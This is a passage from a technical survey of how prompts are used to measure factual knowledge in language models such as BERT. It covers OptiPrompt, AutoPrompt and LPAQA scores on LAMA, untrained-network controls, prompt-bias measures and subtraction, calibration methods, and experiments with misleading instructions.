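Over all relations, the score rises as the search is given more freedom, from ready-made phrases to arbitrary tokens to arbitrary vectors. The manual prompt scores highest on "capital" and its inverse, "capital of", which are LAMA's only one-to-one relations, in which each subject has its own answer. Nearly all of OptiPrompt's shortfall on these two comes from "capital of", where it scored 56.7% and the manual prompt 73.8%. This version of OptiPrompt started from the manual prompt, so tuning lowered the score on that relation.

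Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for this relation and that gradient descent has trouble finding them. Unlike most other relations, the two relations also have no frequent answers, so the answers to the tuning facts don't help with the test facts.

### Guessing from the tuning facts

To find out how much help the tuning facts can give, Zhong and colleagues built two simple classifiers that involve no language model at all. The first always gives the most common answer among a relation's tuning facts. It scored 17.3% on LAMA. (The 22.0% mentioned earlier comes from using the most common answer in LAMA itself, which is not always the same one.)

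The second is a naive Bayes classifier, which also looks at the words in the subject's name. For each possible answer o to relation r, it computes

score(o) = P(o | r) × P(w₁ | o) × P(w₂ | o) × …

Here P(o | r) is the share of the relation's tuning facts that have answer o, and P(w | o) reflects how often the word w occurs in the names that go with o. The classifier adds one to every word count so an unseen word does not reduce the product to zero.

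Suppose that, for the relation "member of", NATO is the answer to 80 tuning facts and FIFA to 20, and that "football" occurs in 19 of the names that go with FIFA and in none that go with NATO. Adding one to each count gives 20 and 1, so the word favours FIFA by about 20 to 1. Because NATO is the answer four times as often, "Ghana Football Association" gets a score about five times as high for FIFA as for NATO if no other word is considered.

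The real classifier learned that subjects with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA, and it scored 59.6% on "member of", where always giving the most common answer scored 2.2%. On "manufacturer" it scored 62.0%, compared with 8.9%, by learning, for example, that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It scored 0.3% on the two capital-city relations. Its average over all relations was 24.6%, not far below the 31.1% that BERT achieved with manual prompts.

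### Tuning prompts on an untrained network

These classifiers show that the tuning facts contain usable patterns, but not that a prompt can pick them up. To test that, Zhong and colleagues tuned prompts on networks that could not have any factual knowledge. In one control, they replaced BERT's token vectors with random numbers and kept its other weights. BERT uses the same vectors to score possible answers, so this scrambled its output as well as its input. In the other control, they randomised every weight. They also trained all the weights of both networks on the tuning facts, to better estimate how many LAMA facts are predictable from the tuning facts alone.

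Averaging the published results for the 41 relations gives these scores:

| Method | Trained BERT | Random token vectors | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 4 | 0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 20 | 17 |
| Training all the weights | – | 26 | 21 |

OptiPrompt thus correctly predicted about a sixth of LAMA's facts using a network that had not been trained on any text. In both controls, about 16 points of its score came from giving the most common answer. On the "continent" relation it scored 72.3%, the same as answering "Antarctica" every time. For the languages people speak, it answered English for some people and French for others. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether those answers depended on the people's names or simply mixed the two languages in roughly the right proportion. OptiPrompt scored similarly, between 17% and 20%, on untrained versions of a larger BERT,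 RoBERTa and ALBERT.

Prompts made of real tokens can also encode common answers. AutoPrompt scored zero on an untrained network, where searching for tokens is hard, but it learned common answers easily on the trained BERT. For the relation "position held", it found "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]." With this prompt, BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test, so AutoPrompt's 27.2% accuracy on that relation is just the proportion of bishops. Shin and colleagues had barred the training answers from appearing in their prompts, but "consecrated" hints at "bishop" without using the word.

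LPAQA has much less freedom, but it still picked up some of the same pattern. The manual prompt for this relation was "[X] has the position of [MASK]", and LPAQA's version only adds the word "a" before the blank. A person would probably regard the two prompts as equivalent, but the added word raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%.

Other evidence also suggests that tests on an untrained network understate what a prompt can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tuned prefixes, a relative of soft prompts, to make GPT-2 label words by part of speech. On an untrained GPT-2, the prefix scored 13.1%, barely more than always giving the most common label. They then assigned each distinct word a random label, so that GPT-2 could not have known the right answers. A prefix for the trained GPT-2 learned these labels with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 7.7%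 for the untrained network. Training on ordinary text apparently gives a network mechanisms that a prefix can use to store new information. With the trained BERT, OptiPrompt could therefore have learned enough to score above the 17% it got from an untrained one.

Vectors can also hold a lot of such information. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tuned one input vector until a frozen model reproduced a chosen text. A single vector could hold 65 tokens of random words with Pythia-160M, a model not much larger than BERT-base, and 792 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. OptiPrompt tunes about five vectors per relation on many facts at once, so it is unlikely to store that much, but a few common answers would need little of that space.

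### Facts that are hard to guess

Zhong and colleagues split LAMA in two to compare the prompts on facts that tuning could not easily have taught them. A fact counts as easy if naive Bayes or either of the two randomised networks predicts it correctly after training on the tuning facts. The remaining 69% count as hard.

| Prompt | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) | Lead over manual on hard facts |
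|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 41.5 | 24.3 | – |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 | 1.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 2.4 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 8.7 |

AutoPrompt led the manual prompts by 11.1 points on the whole test, and on the hard facts most of that lead disappears. OptiPrompt keeps about half of its 17.5-point lead. It also stays 6.3 points ahead of AutoPrompt, almost the same as its lead on the full test, so its advantage over AutoPrompt does not seem to come mainly from better guessing. (The scores in the easy column are less reliable than they look, because every relation has equal weight and "capital of" has only one easy fact. AutoPrompt got that fact right and OptiPrompt got it wrong, which shifts their averages by 2.4 points.)

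Some of the lead that searched and tuned prompts have on hard facts comes from faults in the manual prompts. "[X] is [MASK] citizen" scored 0.0% because an adjective fits the blank. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT predicted "Danish", while the correct answer in LAMA was the name of a country. LPAQA's "[X] is a citizen of [MASK]" scored 41.5% on the same relation. The manual prompt for religion scored 0.6%. Without these two relations, LPAQA's lead on the hard facts disappears, AutoPrompt's falls to about 1 point and OptiPrompt's to about 7.

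In the citizenship case, the better prompt indicated the form of the answer, and BERT supplied the country. This seems a fair way to measure knowledge, and a person could have made the same correction to the prompt after looking at a few wrong answers.

The split between easy and hard facts is only approximate. BERT may know an easy fact perfectly well, such as that Porsche makes the Porsche Cayenne. A hard fact is one that three particular models failed to guess, and a tuned prompt on a trained BERT may use patterns that none of them found. A habit of giving common answers also causes most of its errors on the hard facts. When asked for Snowdon's continent, BERT answered "Europe" with LPAQA's prompt and "Antarctica" with AutoPrompt's and OptiPrompt's. With the manual prompt it answered "Wales", which is true but counts as an error.

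### How much of the gain is learning

The untrained network stores no facts, so any correct answers OptiPrompt gets from it must come from the tuning data. Because tuned prompts can learn from that data, LAMA scores obtained with them are no longer a safe lower bound on how many facts a model stores.

It is much harder to say how much of the gain on a trained model comes from learning. Subtracting the control's 17% from OptiPrompt's 48.6% is unreliable because it assumes that BERT knows none of the facts that the control guessed. The result, 32%, is almost exactly the manual prompts' score, which would suggest that tuning drew out nothing new. But if "French" is the right answer for 17 of 100 test facts, and BERT already knew 10 of those, subtracting all 17 removes 10 facts that BERT knew. The subtraction may also remove too little, since a prompt may learn more from its tuning facts when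 it has a trained model to work with.

The results for single relations are easier to interpret than the average:

| Relation | Manual, trained BERT | OptiPrompt, trained BERT | OptiPrompt, all weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position played on a team | 0.5 | 44.0 | 41.7 |
| Continent | 25.4 | 86.3 | 72.3 |
| Country of citizenship | 0.0 | 47.1 | 10.0 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 20.6 | 0.3 |

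For the position played on a team, the gain from tuning comes almost entirely from answering "midfielder", and OptiPrompt scored only 4.3% on that relation's hard facts. For citizenship, the control explains little of the gain. Tuning gained nothing for place of birth, where common answers are little help.

If easy and hard facts are weighted by how many there are of each, very roughly a third of OptiPrompt's improvement over the manual prompts comes from hard facts. That is probably the best available estimate of how much of the improvement is due to better retrieval, though it could be too high or too low for the reasons above. In their survey of the field, *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) still considered it unclear whether optimized prompts do better because they leak new knowledge into the model.

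Language models plausibly hold more factual knowledge than their answers show. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured the factual knowledge of three models from their answers and from their internal states. The internal measure found more knowledge in every model, by 40% on average.

### Tuned prompts as measuring instruments

A learned guess may be as useful as a recalled fact to someone who only wants correct answers to similar questions, but it can change the conclusion when comparing what different models know. With manual prompts, RoBERTa trailed the larger BERT by 8.6 points on a version of LAMA suited to both. When Zhong and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the difference shrank to 2.6 points. But when both models started untrained, the same training left RoBERTa 1.8 points ahead of BERT, so RoBERTa may have caught up partly by learning better from the tuning facts.

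The same problem affects attempts to measure skills. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes counting how many tuned vectors a frozen model needs before its performance on a task stops improving. A small number would mean that the ability was already easy to bring out. On chess games, a 70-million-parameter model kept improving up to about 512 vectors, yet even the best-scoring model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors were using scattered mechanisms in the model, mostly to imitate surface features such as the format of a move. The study has no untrained model for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from what the vectors learned from the 28 million tokens of chess tuning data.

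An even stronger form of tuning can make a model produce text it never learned, so the result no longer measures knowledge. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a way to check whether a model has lost information that someone tried to remove. The check tunes a few vectors until the model produces the target text. It needed about three vectors on average whether or not the model had been trained on that text, and it could also make the model produce strings of random characters. OptiPrompt does not see its test answers, so its scores are more informative, but an untrained control reveals the weakness in both methods.

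Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to separate eliciting from teaching by how much information training takes in. They add up the model's loss on each of n training examples when it first meets them, and subtract n times the trained model's average loss on new examples:

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final test loss)

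Suppose the loss falls from 2 bits to 0.5. If it stays at 2 bits for the first 10 of 100 examples and then drops, the total loss above 0.5 bits is 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. If it falls steadily over all 100, the total is about 75 bits, although the final accuracy may be the same. An ability the model already has should usually need less information to bring out. This measure might not help much on LAMA, because "always answer Antarctica" also takes very few examples to learn.

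A more direct remedy is to choose facts that can't be inferred from one another. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used such facts to test whether supposedly deleted knowledge remained in a model. They trained the model on some of the deleted facts, such as the years of historical events, and tested it on others. This recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from the model's original training, which suggests that most of the knowledge had only been hidden. The test is valid only if the same training doesn't help a model that never saw either set of facts, which they checked with randomly generated names and birth years. Most LAMA relations would fail that requirement, but the two capital-city relations come close to meeting it, and on those the manual prompt did best.

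## Measuring how far a prompt pushes a model toward an answer

BERT-base completes "Albanians is affiliated with the [MASK] religion." with "Christian", while the correct answer in LAMA is "Muslim". Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, traced the error to the template. When they replaced "Albanians" with a second [MASK], so that the sentence named no group, BERT still predicted "Christian" with a probability of about 90%.

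A prompt-only query like this one examines the trained model itself, unlike the controls with untrained networks. It also works for manual prompts and takes only one extra run per template.

Xu and colleagues let the models choose only among words of the right type, such as cities for a place of birth. Zhong and colleagues had no such restriction, so the two sets of scores differ. On BERT-base, the restriction goes with a rise from 31.1% to 37.1% for manual prompts, but only from 48.6% to 49.4% for OptiPrompt. Manual prompts probably gain more because some of them, like "[X] is [MASK] citizen", don't make clear what kind of word should fill the blank. OptiPrompt's lead is therefore 12.3 points here instead of 17.5. (Xu and colleagues also tuned their own OptiPrompt vectors, starting from random numbers.)

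### Putting a number on the bias

Without a subject, an unbiased template should make all the candidate answers equally likely, according to Xu and colleagues. They measure the distance from this ideal with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the prompt-only distribution over the candidates, U the uniform distribution, and M the average of the two. Then

bias = ½ Σ P(o) ln(P(o)/M(o)) + ½ Σ U(o) ln(U(o)/M(o))

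where both sums run over the candidate answers o. The result is zero if P is uniform, and it can never exceed ln 2, which is about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit if the logarithms have base 2.

Suppose there are four candidate religions, and the template gives "Christian" a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.033 each. U is 0.25 for every candidate, so M is 0.575 for "Christian" and 0.142 for each of the others. The two sums are

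0.9 ln(0.9/0.575) + 3 × 0.033 ln(0.033/0.142) ≈ 0.26

0.25 ln(0.25/0.575) + 3 × 0.25 ln(0.25/0.142) ≈ 0.22

and half of each gives a bias of about 0.24 nats, or 0.34 bits.

The result also depends on the number of candidates. If "Christian" has a probability of 0.9 and 99 other answers share the rest, the bias is 0.50 nats, about twice as high as with four candidates. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing prompts for one relation than to comparing relations. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) instead uses 1 − H/H_max, where H is the entropy of the prompt-only distribution and H_max is the entropy of a uniform one. This gives 0.69 for four candidates and 0.83 for a hundred, so it depends less on the number of candidates.

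Averaged over LAMA's 41 relations on BERT-base, manual prompts and LPAQA's mined and paraphrased prompts had similar levels of bias, AutoPrompt had more, and OptiPrompt had the most. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found a similar order in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, using the entropy of the ten highest-scoring words. Lower entropy means more bias, and the maximum for ten words is 2.30. Manual prompts scored 2.08, AutoPrompt 1.90 and P-tuning, a soft-prompt method, 1.75. Prefix-tuning, which here added tuned vectors to a manual prompt, scored 2.00.

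On RoBERTa-large, however, Xu and colleagues found almost the same bias for all four kinds of prompt, between 0.55 and 0.58, although OptiPrompt still beat the manual prompts by 12.1 points on LAMA. The amount of bias alone therefore cannot explain the lead. Which answers a template favours also matters, because a strong preference raises the score only if those answers are common in the test.

### How much a favourite answer can score

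Xu and colleagues tested this by giving every question the template's favourite answer, whatever the subject. They did so on LAMA and on WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations in which every answer to a relation is equally common. The figures are percentages of correct answers on BERT-base:

| Prompt | LAMA, favourite answer only | LAMA, normal use | WIKI-UNI, favourite answer only | WIKI-UNI, normal use |
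|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.2 | 37.1 | 1.1 | 20.0 |
| LPAQA | 6.4 | 38.1 | 1.7 | 19.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5 | 43.9 | 1.7 | 20.6 |
| OptiPrompt | 16.5 | 49.4 | 1.7 | 23.1 |

Always giving the most common answer among the tuning facts scored 17.3% on LAMA in Zhong and colleagues' study. The answers that OptiPrompt's prompts push the model toward most strongly score almost as well. Removing the facts that are easy to guess from the subject's name does not lower their score, which is 17.6% on LAMA-UHN, a version of LAMA without those facts.

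These figures do not measure the inflation exactly, because BERT may have learned some of the facts for which the favourite answer is correct. WIKI-UNI better shows how much of OptiPrompt's advantage depends on common answers. OptiPrompt's lead over manual prompts falls from 12.3 points on LAMA to 3.1 on WIKI-UNI, and AutoPrompt's falls from 6.8 to 0.6. But WIKI-UNI is harder for every prompt, which also makes the gaps smaller. As a share of the manual prompts' score, OptiPrompt's lead falls from about a third to about a sixth.

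### Similar predictions for different facts

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built the WIKI-UNI dataset to test whether BERT's answers would change if the correct answers had a very different distribution. For each relation, they sampled facts from Wikidata and counted how often each answer occurred. They dropped answers that were rarer than the median and sampled the median number of facts for each of the others. If three answers had 2, 5 and 9 facts, for example, they would drop the first and keep 5 facts for each of the other two. The final dataset has about 70,000 facts.

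With manual prompts, the larger BERT model concentrated on a few answers in both datasets:

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions covered by BERT's five most common predictions | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

For more than half of the relations, the frequencies of BERT's predictions on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.8. The prompt-only distribution also correlated with the predictions on WIKI-UNI, at above 0.6 for more than half of the relations.

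Cao and colleagues conclude that earlier LAMA scores mainly measured how well a prompt fits the dataset's answers, and that masked models are not reliable stores of facts. The first conclusion seems too strong for manual prompts. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the answers that manual prompts favour scored only 5.2% on LAMA, while normal use of the same prompts scored 37.1%. BERT may also have scored lower on WIKI-UNI (16.5%) than on LAMA (30.4%) because it saw fewer of WIKI-UNI's facts in training. Those facts come straight from Wikidata, while LAMA's come from a collection that matches Wikidata facts with sentences of text.

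The evidence on searched prompts is more convincing. For the relation "work location", the manual prompt "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0% on LAMA, while a mined prompt, "[X] was born in [Y]", scored 40.3%. The mined prompt is about birthplace rather than workplace, but its prompt-only distribution was much closer to the distribution of LAMA's answers. Cao and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and got 19.1 for the manual prompt and 2.2 for the mined one.

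Averaged over relations, prompts with a lower divergence had higher accuracy, but the comparison covers only three sets of prompts. The divergence also falls when a prompt makes the right kind of word more likely, which is overfitting only in a loose sense. This explains some of the change for citizenship, where replacing "[X] is [Y] citizen" with "[X] returned to [Y]" lowered the divergence from 24.7 to 6.3 and raised accuracy from 0% to 43.6%.

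### Subtracting the template's influence

Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. A masked model first turns the blank and its context into a vector, and the output layer then converts this vector into a score for every word. They computed this vector once for the real question and once for the prompt-only query, and subtracted the second from the first:

v_debiased = v(template with subject) − v(template without subject)

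The output layer is essentially linear, so subtracting the vectors amounts to subtracting the scores, apart from a fixed amount that some models add for each word. Since these scores are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, the method roughly ranks each answer by

P(answer | template with subject) / P(answer | template without subject)

Suppose adding "Albanians" lowers the probability of "Christian" from 0.9 to 0.7 and raises that of "Muslim" from 0.033 to 0.2. The ratios of new to old probability are about 0.8 and 6, so "Muslim" ranks first even though "Christian" is still more probable. The ratio can also mislead, because an answer that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 10 and would rank above both, although it is still very unlikely.

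The subtraction corrected some errors. BERT had predicted "midfielder" as the position of the ice hockey player Vladislav Tretiak and "Intel" as the developer of Apple's iChat. After the subtraction, it predicted "goaltender" and "Apple". BERT evidently contained some information about these subjects that the template's influence had outweighed.

The effect on accuracy was very different for the two datasets:

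| Prompt | WIKI-UNI before | WIKI-UNI after | LAMA before | LAMA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 20.0 | 24.2 | 37.1 | 32.4 |
| LPAQA | 19.7 | 24.3 | 38.1 | 31.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 20.6 | 24.7 | 43.9 | 33.4 |
| OptiPrompt | 23.1 | 25.7 | 49.7 | 34.1 |

(Xu and colleagues print OptiPrompt's original LAMA score as both 49.4 and 49.7.)

Xu and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy on LAMA as the loss of correct answers that BERT gave only because the template favoured them. In support, they report that for AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, up to about 90% of the new errors were on facts whose answers the template had favoured. But the subtraction lowers the scores of those answers, so most new errors would be on such facts even if BERT had known them. In a second test, they removed all facts whose answers were among the 32 the template favoured most, and the subtraction improved accuracy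 on the rest of LAMA by up to 10.8 points. This test has the same weakness, because it left out the facts that the subtraction was most likely to make BERT get wrong.

The gains on WIKI-UNI are better evidence, because the favoured answers are still in the test but no more common than others. The gains were similar on other models, averaging 3.4 points on the larger BERT and 4.1 on RoBERTa-large. Llama 2, a generative model with 7 billion parameters, also gained about 4.5 points on WIKI-UNI and lost 1.2 to 3.5 on LAMA.

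After the subtraction, OptiPrompt still beat the manual prompts in all nine combinations of the three masked models and three datasets, by between 0.6 and 6.4 points. AutoPrompt beat them in only four. Zhong and colleagues' results on hard facts also show a moderate real advantage for OptiPrompt and little for AutoPrompt.

### Calibration with a meaningless input

Meaningless inputs were already used to correct answers in classification. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive review with their labels, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, when the ideal was 50%.

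Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless input. If a real review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative", the results are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, this raises the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. The solved examples stay in the prompt during the "N/A" query, so the correction also covers biases from their labels or order.

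Contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on news topics from 43.9% to 73.9% without solved examples. On SST-2 with eight examples, it raised a smaller GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0%, but the largest model was already at 95.6% and did not improve. Zhao and colleagues also found that calibration made the scores of different prompt formats more alike. Comparing two uncalibrated prompts may therefore partly measure which has the better threshold, and a person can correct the threshold without searching for new wording.

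Calibration raised the largest GPT-3's score on LAMA from 23.5% to 30.1% when the prompt contained no examples, whereas Xu and colleagues' subtraction lowered scores on the same benchmark. The set of possible answers probably explains much of the difference. GPT-3 could answer with any word, so calibration could suppress common words that were not plausible answers. BERT had to choose among words of the right type, and the subtraction mainly made LAMA's common answers less likely. With eight examples in the prompt, calibration no longer improved GPT-3's score.

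### Tuning a prompt to have less bias

Wang, Lu and colleagues tried to prevent the bias during tuning. They first removed some of the tuning facts so that each relation's two most common answers appeared only as often as the third. This made P-tuning's prompts less biased but lowered their LAMA accuracy from 49.4% to 48.8%. Prefix-tuning's accuracy fell from 47.5% to 42.3%.

Their method, MeCoD, keeps all the facts and adds two terms to the loss:

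L = L_facts − 0.2 × L_entropy + 0.1 × L_contrast

L_facts is the usual loss on the tuning facts. L_entropy is higher when the model, given a query without a subject, spreads probability evenly over a selected set of answers, so subtracting it rewards an even spread. L_contrast compares the vector at the blank with the vectors of possible answers, and is lower when the blank's vector is close to that of the correct answer and far from those of the favoured wrong answers.

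On BERT-base, MeCoD raised the entropy of P-tuning's prompts from 1.75 to 2.14. It raised their accuracy from 49.4% to 50.4% on LAMA and from 22.3% to 22.9% on WIKI-UNI. The bias measure therefore improved much more than accuracy did.

One published example suggests a reason. Before MeCoD, a model given a prefix-tuned prompt about native languages ranked "French", "Russian" and "English" first, second and fifth when the subject was missing. Afterwards, they ranked between 213th and 279th, although all three were still at the top when the prompt named a person. MeCoD seems to have changed the response to a missing subject without necessarily removing the bias toward common languages when a subject was present. The entropy measure would not detect this, because it covers the ten highest-scoring words whether or not they are languages. A prompt-only query is probably a less reliable test of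 bias once tuning has used it as a target.

### Whether a uniform distribution is the right reference

A model with perfect knowledge would not give a uniform answer to a prompt-only query. If it does not know who the subject is, its best answer is an average over all the subjects that might fit:

P(answer | template) = Σ P(subject | template) × P(answer | subject, template)

If most people who might appear in such a sentence speak French, then "French" should have a high probability. In LAMA, "Jazz" is the answer to more than 70% of the facts about genre. A template that gives "Jazz" a probability of 70% has a large bias by Xu and colleagues' measure, but that probability roughly matches how often "Jazz" is the answer in LAMA.

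The measure counts some of a template's meaning as bias. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, templates for the relation "instance of" with no subject filled in gave "science" an average probability of 8.3%, but the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements." gave it 52.8%. A person reading that template might also think of chemistry.

A uniform reference is still reasonable for a test like WIKI-UNI, in which all answers are equally common. For other tests, one could replace it with the expected distribution of answers, π, and rank the answers by

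P(answer | question) × π(answer) / P(answer | template)

If π is uniform, this is the same as dividing by the prompt-only probability, and if π already matches the prompt-only probabilities, the ranking does not change. The right choice of π depends on the purpose. There is reason to keep a preference for common answers when the goal is accuracy on questions like those in LAMA, and to remove it when the goal is to compare how much factual knowledge different models store.

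### Whether a meaningless input is really meaningless

The correction also assumes that a placeholder removes the input and changes nothing else. But BERT was trained to treat [MASK] as a hidden word, so it may process "[MASK] was born in [MASK]" as a sentence about an unknown but typical person. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that masking the subject may not be the best way to estimate the bias.

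The choice of placeholder affects the results. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments on SST-2, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 74.2% with "N/A", 69.1% with "the" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. On news topics, accuracy was 64.5% with "N/A" and 57.3% with "abc". Averaging over "N/A", [MASK] and an empty input gave 79.0% on SST-2 and 66.5% on news topics, so using several placeholders seems safer than relying on one.

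Tasks with two inputs cause a more serious problem. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out that replacing both the question and the sentence in QNLI with "N/A" makes them identical, so a model may reasonably label the sentence as answering the question. Contextual calibration then corrects for a bias that real inputs do not trigger. On PaLM 2-S, a small version of a Google model, it lowered QNLI accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%. Over 13 tasks, it lowered that model's average from 66.2% to 62.4% but raised the larger PaLM 2-L's average from 75.2% to 77.8%.

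*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes using random words from the task's texts instead of "N/A". In tests by Zhou, Wan and colleagues, this also lowered the small model's average, to 65.0%. Their own method, batch calibration, instead averages the model's scores for each label over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs and subtracts that average from each input's score for the label. This raised the two models' averages to 74.4% and 81.1%, and about ten inputs were enough for good results.

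Batch calibration avoids the need for a meaningless input, but it requires a balanced batch because the average it subtracts reflects the inputs as well as the prompt. If nine out of ten reviews in a batch really are positive, subtracting the average would remove some of the correct preference for "positive".

### Prompt-only queries on recent models

Researchers still use such queries on models of 2025 and 2026, mostly to correct or diagnose classifiers. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends contextual calibration to labels of several tokens, and *RBCorr* (2026) uses it as a baseline for a new method of correcting answer preferences. *TriCalRAG* (2026) applies contextual and batch calibration when diagnosing computer faults, to check whether a general preference for certain labels explains very lopsided predictions.

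*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. Guo and Yuan prompted five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, with solved examples that used 20 different pairs of label words. The models often gave almost every input the same label. With "circle" and "square" as labels, all five nearly always answered "circle". A model that gives every input the same label scores about 50% on a balanced test, so accuracy alone does not show whether it is ignoring the input or reading it and getting half the answers wrong.

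A query containing only the place for the answer, with no examples or input, correctly predicted which label would dominate in 28 of 37 such cases. Some of the failures occurred because solved examples can reverse a model's preference. One model slightly favored "safe" over "unsafe" with no examples, but answered "unsafe" to every input when given four or more. A prompt-only query should therefore include the examples if the real prompt does.

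Guo and Yuan tested 86 combinations of model and label pair, and 45 had this problem with eight examples. Contextual calibration fixed 16. Batch calibration restored a balanced mix of labels in all 45, but good accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the corrected scores carried no information about the input, and in eight of those no other correction of this kind worked either.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, found no benefit from contextual calibration for Qwen3-8B on tasks with ordered labels, such as ratings from "very negative" to "very positive". Calibrating with a meaningless input lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised by 3.3 points the share of answers that changed when the label numbering was reversed.

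These recent studies compare label words, solved examples and corrections, but they do not compare manual prompts with the long instructions that current optimizers write. The measure would be harder to apply to such instructions because many of the tasks have no short list of possible answers, and a service that returns only text does not reveal the probabilities. For a classification prompt, one could still send several meaningless inputs many times and count the labels that come back.

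## Experiments with misleading and irrelevant instructions

A prompt can bias a model toward a particular answer, and its instruction can also direct the model to the wrong task. Webson and Pavlick found in 2021 that such instructions, like asking "Is this French?" when the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, often did little harm to accuracy. A model that relied on the instruction to know what to do should have become much less accurate. More recent models follow instructions much more closely, and a misleading prompt can greatly reduce their accuracy.

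### Five kinds of template

Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for RTE, the small two-class inference dataset. Each template contains the premise and the hypothesis, usually in that order, with one of five kinds of text around them:

| Category | Added text | Example, after the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | The real task | Are we justified in saying that "[hypothesis]"? |
| Moderately misleading | A related task | Can that be paraphrased as: "[hypothesis]"? |
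| Extremely misleading | An unrelated task | Is the sentiment positive? [hypothesis] |
| Irrelevant | A stray remark | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "[hypothesis]"? |
| Null | Nothing | [hypothesis] |

The label words were always "yes" and "no" in this comparison. To avoid cherry-picking, the researchers finished the templates before evaluating them and afterwards edited them only for a separate test of punctuation.

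The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They included several sizes of T5 and of T0, a version of T5 trained on dozens of datasets phrased as instructions, but not on inference. T0++ had the most such training. The number of labelled examples ranged from 0 to 256, with four random samples at each size. The 11-billion-parameter models were tested only with 0 and 16 examples. GPT-3 was run once, with its 16 examples included in the prompt, while the other models were trained on theirs.

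### Irrelevant text worked as well as instructions

Once the models had examples, irrelevant templates did about as well as instructive ones, on every model and with any number of examples. The other categories gave mixed results:

| Model | Examples | Significantly worse than instructive templates |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 4 to 256 | Moderately misleading, null |
| T5, 770 million | 4 to 256 | None |
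| T5, 3 billion | 4 to 256 | Moderately misleading, null |
| T0, 3 billion | 4 to 256 | Extremely misleading, null |
| T5, 11 billion | 16 | Both misleading kinds, null |
| T0, 11 billion | 16 | Extremely misleading, null |
| T0++, 11 billion | 16 | Moderately misleading, null |
| GPT-3 | 16 | Null |
| T0, 3 billion | 0 | Null |
| T0, 11 billion | 0 | Extremely misleading, irrelevant, null |
| T0++, 11 billion | 0 | All four |

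GPT-3 and the smallest T5 showed no significant loss with either kind of misleading template, although Webson and Pavlick write that every model did significantly worse with at least one kind. GPT-3 was run only once, so a real loss could easily have gone unnoticed. Oddly, some models did worse with templates for a related task and others with templates for an unrelated one.

Null templates were usually far worse, and GPT-3 scored below 50% with them. But when the blank stood between the two sentences, ALBERT learned nearly as fast as with the average instructive template once it had 32 examples. A well-known inference template by Schick and Schütze is also little more than the two sentences, a blank and some punctuation, and models learned as fast with it as with full instructions.

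Punctuation may explain some of the success of the irrelevant templates, which put the hypothesis in quotation marks and end with a question mark. Removing these marks substantially reduced the accuracy of ALBERT and T0, but not that of T5. The templates were not entirely uninformative, because a quoted sentence, a question mark and a choice between "yes" and "no" already suggest a question about whether the sentence is true.

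Without examples, most models scored barely above chance. T0++ was the only one to do significantly better with instructive templates than with each of the other kinds, but it still did well with some misleading or irrelevant ones. It scored 78% when the template asked "Is this grammatically correct?", the same as with the instructive "Are we justified in saying". It scored 72% when the template contained a remark about the inflections of Middle English.

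### Why obeying the instruction counts as an error

Webson and Pavlick scored every answer against the correct answer to the inference question, whatever the template asked. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that judged grammar when the template asked it to would answer "yes" every time and score 52.7%, the share of pairs in which the premise implies the hypothesis.

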